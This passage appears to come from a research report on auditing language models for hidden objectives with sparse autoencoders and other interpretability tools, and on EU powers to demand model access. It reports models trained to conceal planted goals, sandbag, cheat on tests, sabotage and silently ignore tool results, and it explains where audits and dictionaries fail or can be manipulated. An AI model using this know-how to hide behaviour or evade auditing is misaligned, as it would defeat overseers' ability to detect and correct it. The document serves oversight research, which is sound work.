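Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the model in 2026, describe how two stages of training planted the objective:

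1. The model learned from a body of text that included invented documents about an academic paper, supposedly by a group at Oxford. The fictional paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, from a preference for chocolate in recipes to an aversion to telling users to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

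To win, an auditor had to work out that the model's odd habits had a common cause. Noticing one habit, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, was not enough.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found its objective without being told what it was. This is encouraging for auditing in general, but it is weaker evidence that SAEs help, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier success at the task "crucially relied on training data access". Someone who can search the training text for "reward model" may find the fictional paper without looking at any features.

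A team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to replace human auditors. These agents could find the objective when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the flawed model, but they failed when the SAE's training text left out the invented documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues draw two worrying conclusions from this. The successful SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data. SAEs may also form features only for concepts that appear often and explicitly in their own training text, which would make them poor tools for finding a goal that a model had pieced together from scattered hints.

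A company could protect private data by training its dictionary only on public text, but this would resemble the condition in which the agents failed. A dictionary trained on the company's training data would probably be more useful to an auditor, but riskier to publish.

Another of the agents in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) held hundreds of probing conversations at once. It found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. It also found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, so conversation alone can reveal some hidden problems.

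### Features compared with written descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same flawed model to compare SAEs with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in sentences. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the 2025 game. They trained both tools on general text that contained none of the invented documents. Both tools read the same layer, just before the middle of the model.

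Without access to the training data, the auditor found the objective 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools, including the SAE, according to Anthropic. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but the auditor found none for the general idea of reward-model bias. Adding the SAE didn't reliably help even when the auditor could search the training data.

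A 13% success rate is more useful than it looks, because an auditor can repeat the investigation. If ten attempts were independent, there would be about a 75% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁰) that at least one would succeed, compared with about 26% if the success rate were 3%. Someone would still have to recognise the correct report among about nine wrong ones, which would be hard in a real audit.

The comparison favoured the NLA in one respect. Its verbaliser, the part that writes the descriptions, started as a copy of the flawed model and so had already learned about the fictional paper. The SAE had no such advantage. The auditor may not care where a correct answer comes from, but a description could reflect what the verbaliser had already learned rather than what the model was computing at that moment.

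The researchers also changed the marking scheme because they thought the earlier one gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. They marked 22 reports by hand to calibrate the new scheme, then finalized it before scoring all the runs. This procedure is reasonable, but it means the people who made the NLA also decided what counted as success.

The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but never the reward model. An outsider with a tool for only that layer would probably have missed the objective.

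Searching the right data worked better than any of this. When the auditor could search only the text from the first stage of training, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. It did worse when it could search the data from every stage, because it expected the fault to come from later training and looked mostly there. But real flaws may have no training document that reveals them, and an auditor would then need another method.

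### AuditBench and Goodfire's dictionary

Testing a tool on a single planted objective gives little evidence of how it would do on other flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

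The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in some models with example conversations that showed it, and in others with 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stricter one that also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two training methods gave 56 models.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and, in most set-ups, use one additional tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each of the 13 set-ups 16 times on every model, for more than 11,000 audits in all. The table shows some of the overall success rates.

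| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Needs activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Batches of prompts that make the model write the user's side | No | 53.2% |
| Batches of prompts that supply the start of the model's answer | No | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tool for probing models | No | 30.9% |
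| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the auditor had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat, partly because it rarely wrote them. The auditor never used raw text continuation in two thirds of the audits that offered it.

All three tools work without access to a model's activations, but they require more control over the prompt format than an ordinary chat service allows. A company could give auditors that control without revealing anything about the model's internals. On this evidence, auditors should make it one of the first things they ask for.

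The five tools that needed activations raised the success rate, on average, from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had only the milder training against confession. They made little difference for equivalent models trained on conversations, and they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points for models with the stricter training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that SAEs gave "little benefit on any target model type".

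The SAE tool used Goodfire's published dictionary and its labels. The researchers ran each flawed model on 50 fixed prompts, read the activations at layer 50 and listed the 50 strongest features at each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed purely syntactic features and any positions where the features had no common theme, and the auditor received the rest.

The dictionary clearly helped with one of the models, which was sceptical of AI regulation when specific legislation came up. The auditor found this scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, where features related to AI governance and criticism of government prompted the auditor to ask about AI policy. But two of the tools that did not need the model's activations each succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on the same model. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, including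 the filter on the SAE's output, so the result may overstate how much the dictionary helps.

In another case, the auditor failed to follow a good clue from the dictionary. A model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the cheating. A human expert or a stronger AI model might have made better use of this feature.

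AuditBench therefore directly tests a published dictionary, but only in a limited use. The auditor couldn't try the dictionary on its own prompts or steer the model with the features. The tool also listed the flawed model's strongest features without comparing them with the original Llama's, and that comparison might have shown what had changed. Goodfire had trained the dictionary before the flawed models existed, so it had no features made for their new behaviours. Anthropic's earlier agents failed under a similar condition.

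An outsider who downloads a dictionary can do everything this auditor couldn't. The result is still discouraging, because anyone who uses a public dictionary on a modified copy of an open model faces the same mismatch between dictionary and model. A company would avoid this mismatch by retraining its dictionary for each version of its model.

The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from conversations and had been trained more strictly not to confess it. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat. If capable models learn to conceal real flaws this well, auditors may not find those flaws with any of the tools tested so far.

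### Access to the weights without a dictionary

Auditors who can read a model's activations can use them without a dictionary. To measure what a dictionary adds, researchers have to compare it with these other methods as well as with ordinary chat. AuditBench allows such a comparison. Without a dictionary, activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. So did a form of steering derived from prompts that had elicited confessions.

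Comparing a model before and after it acquired a flaw can be simpler still. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent looked at how extra training had changed a model's activations. The agent inferred the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

Shone and Dunlap made the comparison neuron by neuron in models with hidden triggers, models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, and models that had picked up traits from apparently unrelated data. They report that the neurons help an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

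Tests on planted flaws probably overstate how well these tools would work on real ones. Minder and colleagues found that narrow training changes a small part of what a model represents, in a way that is easy to read. A flaw that develops gradually over a model's whole training may leave no such trace, and there may be no clean earlier version to compare the model with.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the auditor retrains a small number of the model's parameters on a fixed set of prompts and answers. This can bring out a hidden behaviour even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The method worked in controlled tests, but nobody has yet compared it with other auditing methods. Companies would have to let auditors retrain a copy of the model, which is a different kind of access from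 reading features.

Some evidence suggests that talking to a model is sometimes not enough to find a hidden problem. In a 2025 auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors had to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was insufficient. This supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show that a dictionary would have let them identify the models.

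### Anthropic's pre-deployment audits

Before releasing a model, Anthropic's own staff use several of these tools to investigate problems that nobody planted. In these audits, features have been more useful for explaining suspicious behavior than for finding it.

Automated tests of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that it sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one case, researchers gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Someone reading the transcript could see this behaviour but couldn't tell why it happened.

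An NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had already worked out 491 before it used the tool. The researchers then traced how SAE features influenced the answer and found that a feature for "ends in 91", active from Claude's own calculation, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. The NLA had also mentioned deception, but only when Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. The dictionary was useful here as an independent check on the NLA, which can invent details.

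NLAs also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before anything in the user's message hinted at it. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. As in the 2025 game, the decisive evidence came from the training data, which outsiders can seldom access.

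Anthropic's researchers also use NLAs to estimate how often Claude believes it is being tested. They pick 50 random positions in a response, generate a description for each, and count the transcript as test-aware if any description refers to a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The figure was 16% in a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never said it was being tested. For ordinary conversations on Claude.ai, the figure was below 1%.

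Counting a transcript as test-aware when just one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test magnifies small errors. If each description had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly mentioning a test, nearly 5% of transcripts would count as test-aware by mistake (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The researchers flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing tests. They treat 4% as a rough noise level. On 10 of 16 tests, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those 10, Claude never mentioned being tested.

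The measure generally moved in the expected direction when researchers made test prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from believing it was in a test. But in the blackmail test it was lower than the rate at which Claude openly said it suspected a test, so it must have missed some cases. It is better suited to comparing two tests than to estimating how often Claude believes it is being tested.

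Anthropic has also tested its audits as a whole. It trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and had auditors examine them without telling them what was wrong. The main result is the title of its January 2026 report, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. The researchers had not trained these models to hide what they were doing, so the test provides little evidence about whether an audit would catch a careful saboteur. Because the audits combined many methods, the test also can't show how much any one of them contributed.

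### Whether the tools add anything to the transcript

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had planted in the models. They had an AI system search the models' answers for anything unexpected and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding mistake because some parameter names had misled it. Renaming the parameters should then prevent the mistake, and the researchers could check such a prediction by rerunning the model.

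They then gave another AI model the original transcript and one proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also consult an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle up to five times. None of those with tools did better than a predictor that had only read the transcript. This held for both models studied and all three families of predictor, despite many attempts to get more out of the tools.

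In the Gemma example, the NLA's description helped the predictor by pointing to the misleading names. But in other cases the tools' output left out the relevant fact or was misleading, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The tools usually described the detail in the prompt and the resulting behaviour, both of which a reader could already see, but they almost never showed that the detail had caused the behaviour.

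These findings are more credible because the researchers who reported them had good reason to hope that their own tools would help. Karvonen led the work on activation oracles, and Ong and Kantamneni were lead authors on the NLA paper.

The predictors could read activations but not change them, which is an important limit of the test. Steering, which does change activations, would have been a better way to answer questions about causes. Most of the behaviours were also simple mistakes or odd choices. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly, which would make the behaviour easier to find with a dictionary.

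Karvonen and colleagues apply the lesson to Anthropic's system cards. Most of the case studies in them don't report what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the internal tools added. One example is the "strategic manipulation" feature in Claude Mythos Preview, where the model's commands already showed the search for grading files. A company could measure this with little extra work by having one person explain an episode from the transcript before another person looks at the features.

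### What outsiders have found for themselves

The clearest evidence that publishing a dictionary helps auditors would be an outsider using it to find an unknown safety problem in a released model. None of the audits described above did this. AuditBench used a public dictionary, but only on flaws that the benchmark's makers had planted.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, come closer. Wu works at Rutgers University and Che at Nvidia, so they are outsiders to the companies whose models they examined. They trained a shared dictionary on four open models and used it to look for anything unusual in a fifth, in four steps:

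1. They ran the same text through the four reference models and encoded the activations as a list of shared features, z.
2. They ran the text through the model under audit and trained a decoder, D, to predict its activations, h, from z.
3. They subtracted the prediction to get the remainder, r = h − Dz.
4. They trained a second dictionary on the remainders, so that its features describe what the reference models don't account for.

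Suppose the fifth model's activation is (3, 5) and the shared features predict (3.48, 4.64). The remainder is (−0.48, 0.36), which is 0.6 times the direction (−0.8, 0.6). This direction stood for harmful intent in an earlier example, where an ordinary dictionary left it out. The second dictionary could include it as a feature.

Wu and Che tested the method by planting three odd objectives in a Mistral model and a Qwen model: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The planted objective was the top-ranked feature in all six test runs. For comparison, they trained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder on the Mistral model, and neither identified the planted objective. Such eccentric objectives are probably easier to spot than a subtle bias, and Wu and Che were testing their own method.

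They also found a group of features in Qwen2.5-7B that nobody had planted. These features, from the second dictionary, concerned emergency powers, the suspension of news media during unrest, and arguments that put public order above individual rights. Steering them changed how often the model refused political requests and how often it framed an issue in terms of law and order, but had no effect on 100 unrelated prompts.

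This is a real finding about a released model, and it is of public interest. But it depends on the models Wu and Che chose for comparison, which were versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo. A different set could have made other features stand out. The shared features left 73% of the variation in Qwen's activations unexplained, compared with 31% to 41% for the four reference models, so the second dictionary had a lot left to describe.

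Shone and Dunlap made a similar discovery without a dictionary. They examined public models whose developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the removal methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of erasing it, and studying the models' neurons helped them show how. Anyone relying on such a model's low test scores would have overestimated its safety.

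Both discoveries depended on open weights, and neither needed a dictionary from the company that made the model. But Wu and Che's method gives companies a new reason to publish dictionaries in a common format, because an auditor could reuse features that others have already labelled and checked. For a closed model, the auditor would still need activations from the company.

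## Whether an auditor can trust a dictionary made by the company under audit

A company's own dictionary could mislead an auditor even if everyone involved is honest. It may describe the model badly, or describe a version customers no longer use. The company, or someone who tampered with its files, could also have made the dictionary misleading on purpose. An auditor can check for each of these problems, but most of the useful checks require activations from the running model.

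### Honest errors

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports that one dictionary Google published for Gemma 3 1B fails to reproduce 1.1% of the variation in activations, and one it published for Gemma 2 2B fails to reproduce 26.7%.

Even if a dictionary fails to reproduce only a very small share of the variation in activations, that share can contain what an auditor is looking for. In the toy dictionary, the squared error of 0.36 for the activation (3, 5) contained the entire signal for harmful intent. That error is 1.8% of the variation if activations lie at an average squared distance of 20 from their mean.

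In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether a dictionary that reconstructs activations well has found the right features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the known directions. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, recovered 43%. The SAEs found the most common directions and missed nearly all the rare ones.

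Real activations may not have the structure that Korznikov and colleagues assumed, so these percentages don't carry over to Claude or Gemma. The researchers therefore also tested dictionaries on real models, comparing normally trained ones with restricted versions, in which they fixed important parts at random values or kept them close to random. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted changes to a model's knowledge, while the normal ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. A company that reports such scores should also report the scores of restricted versions, because a high score alone is weak evidence that training found anything meaningful.

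No other score settles the matter, since researchers have no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality, as McDougall and colleagues acknowledged.

### Differences between training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much two SAEs differ when only the random numbers at the start of training change. They paired each feature in one SAE with its best counterpart in the other, and counted the feature as shared if the pair's encoder directions and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared in dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, and 42% in dictionaries of about 32,000 features for a much smaller model, Pythia 160M. When they trained nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

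Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in the second dictionary responded to fragments of words. An auditor with only the second dictionary would have had no feature for those citations. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, which is discouraging for anyone auditing a frontier model, but longer training increased the overlap.

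Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Their test was less strict because it compared only decoder directions. Reconstructing activations and predicting text depended mostly on features that nearly always reappeared. Features that almost never reappeared were active less often, and removing them had little effect.

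The unstable features also tended to occupy the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided it differently. In two dimensions, one run might learn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both pairs span the same plane, but (1, 0) has similarities of only 0.6 and −0.8 with the second run's features, so it has no match.

Ignoring unstable features would still be risky. Many respond to particular fragments of text, and a phrase that triggers hidden behaviour might look much like one of these fragments. A feature active once in a million tokens has almost no effect on average predictions, but it could matter a great deal on that token.

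A company can reduce the problem by training several dictionaries and pooling their features. Gerasimov and colleagues did this and got a more stable dictionary that reproduced activations about as well as an ordinary one. But the training runs have to be independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's team that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. If two of those dictionaries contain the same features, the shared seed may be part of the reason.

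### A dictionary for a different version of the model

Companies retrain and compress their models, and a dictionary made for one version may not fit the next. A base model's dictionary can usually be adapted to the chat version. McDougall and colleagues cite earlier DeepMind results showing that most features don't need replacing. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a similar result for Dream-7B, a model that fills in missing words in several passes instead of writing from left to right. Dictionaries trained on the base version worked about as well on the instruction-tuned version as dictionaries trained on that version, except at the deepest layer. But transfer failed for the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma, whose weights changed an unusual amount during chat training.

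A dictionary that transfers well on average can also miss the behaviour an auditor cares about. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* examined a small Qwen chat model with a known direction for refusing requests. SAEs trained on the model using web text failed to describe this direction with a few readable features. Training on chat data instead fixed the problem. An auditor studying refusals with the web-text dictionary might have concluded that the model had no clear mechanism for them.

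Compression creates a subtler mismatch between a dictionary and its model. Companies often store weights with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, and they usually judge the result by how well the model still predicts text. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Gemma 2 2B and applied the same Gemma Scope dictionary to the original and rounded versions. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its strengths in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9 on the same text.

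| Bits per weight | Features that survived |
|---|---|
| 8 | 99% |
| 7 | 81% |
| 6 | 51% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 4 | 12% |

When rounded to 7 bits, the model predicted the test text slightly better than the original model did, even though almost a fifth of the features no longer matched. Features with low peak strength were affected most, so a faint sign that the model suspects it is being tested could disappear from the readings first. Duan used the simplest rounding method on small models, and better methods would probably preserve more features. An auditor should still ask how many bits the deployed version uses and whether the company tested the dictionary on that version.

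Pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero, seems less harmful at first. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights in the main layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. The original dictionaries worked nearly as well on the pruned models as newly trained dictionaries did. Borobia and colleagues likewise found that after a careful method removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B, Google's dictionary for the model left only 2.4% of the variation unexplained.

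The pruned Gemma 3 behind that figure could barely predict text. Its perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, had risen from 64 to about 34,000, so the dictionary was accurately rebuilding the activations of a broken model. A low reconstruction error after an update therefore doesn't show that the features still do what they did before. An auditor would have to repeat some steering tests to find out.

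### Choices that could hide a problem

A company could hide a fault without falsifying any numbers by training the dictionary on text in which the fault never appears, choosing a layer where the evidence is weak, or giving an alarming feature a bland label. Honest companies make the same choices for ordinary reasons, so abuse would be hard to prove. No AI company is known to have published a deliberately misleading dictionary.

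The company could train many dictionaries and publish the one that makes its model look best. Suppose a feature that reflects badly on the model appears in 80% of training runs. A company that trains ten dictionaries has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one without it.

Researchers have studied a close parallel in automated decisions about credit and crime, where a company explains its system to an auditor who can't see inside it. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) considers a model owner who deploys a biased model and wants explanations that make it look fair. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that the owner may be able to do this just by choosing which explanation to give. For example, if a rejected loan applicant would have been approved with double the income or as a member of a different demographic group,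 the lender can mention only the income.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured how convincing a misleading explanation of a model can be. They trained simple, readable models to imitate unfair classifiers while appearing at most half as unfair. The imitations still agreed with the originals on more than 81% of decisions in data on reoffending in Florida, and on more than 96% in data from a bank's marketing campaign. They also worked for people whose data wasn't used to build them. An auditor who checked only how often the imitations matched the real decisions would have had little reason to reject them.

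Reconstruction error plays the same role for a dictionary as the rate of agreement does for these imitations, so a good score can't rule out manipulation either. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that a company can mislead an auditor in this way even when everyone can see the system's decisions, as long as the auditor relies on supplied explanations and doesn't inspect the model. The proof doesn't cover feature dictionaries, but an outsider who has a published dictionary and can use the closed model only through a public chat service is in much the same position.

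The best defence is for the auditor to choose how the dictionary is trained. The company would first commit to a particular version of the model. The auditor would then pick the layer, the training text and the random seed, and the company would train the dictionary on its own machines. The company could no longer choose among finished runs, and it would not have to share the model's weights. The auditor would still need training records, or a second run, to confirm that the company had followed the instructions.

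An auditor needs to check the labels separately. If a company had mislabelled 2% of its features, a random sample of 200 would almost certainly include at least one mislabelled feature. If it had mislabelled only 20 in a million, the chance would be about 0.4%. The auditor should therefore concentrate on features that activate on sensitive prompts, whatever their labels, and write new labels for them.

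### Files that someone else has changed

Someone other than the company could also alter a public dictionary or upload a false copy under a trusted name. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that a maliciously altered SAE can change the behaviour of a language model used with it, sometimes with little effect on standard quality scores.

Ahlers and colleagues suggest defences familiar from software security, but they didn't test how well any of them work. A publisher can sign its files and list their hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file. It can also publish enough about the training for others to reproduce the dictionary. Users can compare the model's behaviour with and without the dictionary on varied prompts. A signature shows only who released a file, so it doesn't protect against a dishonest publisher.

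### The checks open to an auditor

An auditor can do several useful checks without holding the weights, but few of them without the company's help.

| Check | What it can reveal | Possible without the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare dictionaries from several training runs | Features that depend on the random start | Yes, from the files alone |
| Try the training method on artificial data | Whether it recovers known features | Yes, with the training code |
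| Measure reconstruction on the auditor's prompts | Subjects that the dictionary describes badly | Yes, if the company returns activations |
| Train a small dictionary | Concepts missing from the company's version | Yes, with activations for millions of tokens |
| Plant a known behaviour | How often the process misses a flaw | Only if the company alters a copy of the model |
| Compare hashes | A changed or substituted file | Yes for the dictionary, but the company must compute the model's hash |
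| Use secure hardware or a cryptographic proof | Whether the audited model is the deployed one | Yes, if the company sets it up |

The auditor should measure the dictionary's reconstruction error on new prompts separately for each subject, because an average can hide a large error on one of them. If the dictionary misses 10% of the variation in the model's activations on ordinary coding tasks but 30% when the model discusses its own oversight, it is a poor guide to the second subject. Features can also stop working on unfamiliar material. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested features for whether a question is answerable and found that they transferred inconsistently to new kinds of data.

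The auditor can then subtract the rebuilt activation from the real one and train a probe on the remainder. If the probe can distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones, the dictionary is missing relevant information. The auditor needs raw activations for this test, not just feature strengths.

An auditor could train a small independent dictionary. Computing costs are low for a single layer, and the auditor may need less data than companies use. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt activations nearly as well as ones trained on 500 million. At the width of Llama 3.3 70B, activations for 5 million tokens would take up about 82 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

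But the individual features were mostly different. For one common type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features in the 5-million-token version closely matched features in the large one. The share rose to 17% at 25 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. An auditor who doesn't know the company's random seed would probably find fewer matches. The runs compared here seem to have shared a seed, since two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same position number in both dictionaries.

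A feature in the auditor's dictionary that has no match in the company's is therefore not evidence of concealment. Comparing what the two dictionaries can detect is more informative. If a feature in the auditor's dictionary reliably activates on evaluation prompts, and no feature or small group of features in the company's does, the auditor can ask the company why.

The company could spoil this check, even by accident, by compressing the activations it supplies. *How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 small and Pythia 1.4B. Simple storage at four bits per number lost more features than changing the random seed did. First rescaling each position in the activation to a common scale largely solved the problem without enlarging the raw file.

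An auditor can run a test like AuditBench on a copy of the company's model. The auditor chooses a behaviour to plant in the copy, and an analyst who doesn't know what it is tries to find it. The company should retrain the dictionary on the altered copy by its usual method, to avoid AuditBench's mismatch between dictionary and model. The test then covers how the company makes and uses dictionaries, not the dictionary it published. The staff who retrain the dictionary shouldn't know what the behaviour is either, because they could choose training text that makes it easy to find.

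The test is better at exposing a bad process than at certifying a good one, because one success proves little. Even if the analyst found all ten planted behaviours, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

To check that the dictionary fits the deployed model, an auditor can send the same prompts to the public service and to the audited copy and compare the answers. This would expose a crude substitution but could miss a compressed version of the model, since Duan found that a model can predict text just as well after many of its features have changed.

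The company can publish hashes of the weights and the dictionary so that the auditor can check that the audited files match them. To show that customers are using the same weights, the company could run the model on chips that sign a record of the software and files they have loaded. The auditor would have to trust the chip's maker, and would need assurance that the company sends all its customers' requests to machines with these chips.

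A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, would require less trust. The company could use one to show that weights with a given hash produced a particular answer or activation, without revealing the weights. Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model, so a company might do it for a few randomly chosen requests. The auditor could then be confident that the activations came from the right model, but would still have to test whether the dictionary describes them well.

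## What governments can require companies to hand over

Most useful checks on a company's dictionary need the company's help, and a government could make that help compulsory. No rule in force in the European Union or the United States appears to mention feature dictionaries. But the EU can demand a model's weights and permission to inspect the model while it runs, so its experts could record activations and use any tool they chose. American rules mostly concern publishing documents and hiring auditors, and let companies decide what the auditors see.

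### The EU's power to inspect a model

The EU's power comes from Article 92 of the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, to evaluate a model if the information a company has supplied is not enough to show whether the company complies with the Act. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is an interface that lets other programs use the model.) The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could make such requests.

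Article 92 doesn't mention weights or activations, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists types of access that include "access to model weights" and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

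The regulation doesn't define "system state". For a language model, the phrase most naturally includes activations, and permission to inspect and modify them would cover both reading features and steering. A company might argue that the phrase means only the surrounding software, such as an agent's files and memory. That argument would make little difference if the Commission also asked for the weights, since its experts could then compute the activations themselves.

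The regulation doesn't mention interpretability tools or trained dictionaries. The Commission could try to obtain an existing dictionary through the clause on employees' access, or by requesting information under Article 91. But the regulation entitles the Commission to the necessary "elements of the general-purpose AI model", and a company could argue that a dictionary is a separate network, not an element of the model. Neither text clearly obliges a company to train a dictionary it doesn't already have.

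An evaluation would go roughly as follows:

1. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards. It could ask at this stage whether the company has dictionaries and how it uses them.
2. The office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states.
3. The Commission issues a decision that gives its reasons, the access it wants and a deadline. It can also set a minimum speed for the connection.
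4. The company provides the access, and the Commission's staff or appointed experts run their tests.
5. If the Commission is considering a fine, it sends the company its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply.

A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the Act.

Two provisions address weaknesses in the voluntary arrangements described earlier. The Commission can make a company switch off logging of evaluators' activity, so the company couldn't learn which features they looked up. The company also may not impose technical limits that "materially impede" a suitable evaluation. A cap on how many activations evaluators may record could break that rule if it prevented them from training an independent dictionary.

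Finding experts may be harder. When the Commission appoints one, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire all have agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI. The regulation doesn't exclude them, but the Commission would have to look most closely at the independence of the outsiders who have the most experience with closed models.

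These powers give the public no right to see a dictionary. Experts must keep business secrets confidential, and the Commission must generally do the same in proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission can make a company justify each claim of secrecy and supply a redacted version. It can also disclose confidential information if it finds "an overriding interest" in doing so, but it must first give the company a chance to object. An academic who wanted to repeat the experts' tests would still depend on the company for access.

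### The Code of Practice and its reference to activations

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) mentions activations more explicitly than any other European text, but it is voluntary. It sets out ways for companies to meet the Act's safety obligations. The European Commission says that the safety chapter concerns only the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. Those companies may show compliance by other means, though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that could influence expectations worldwide.

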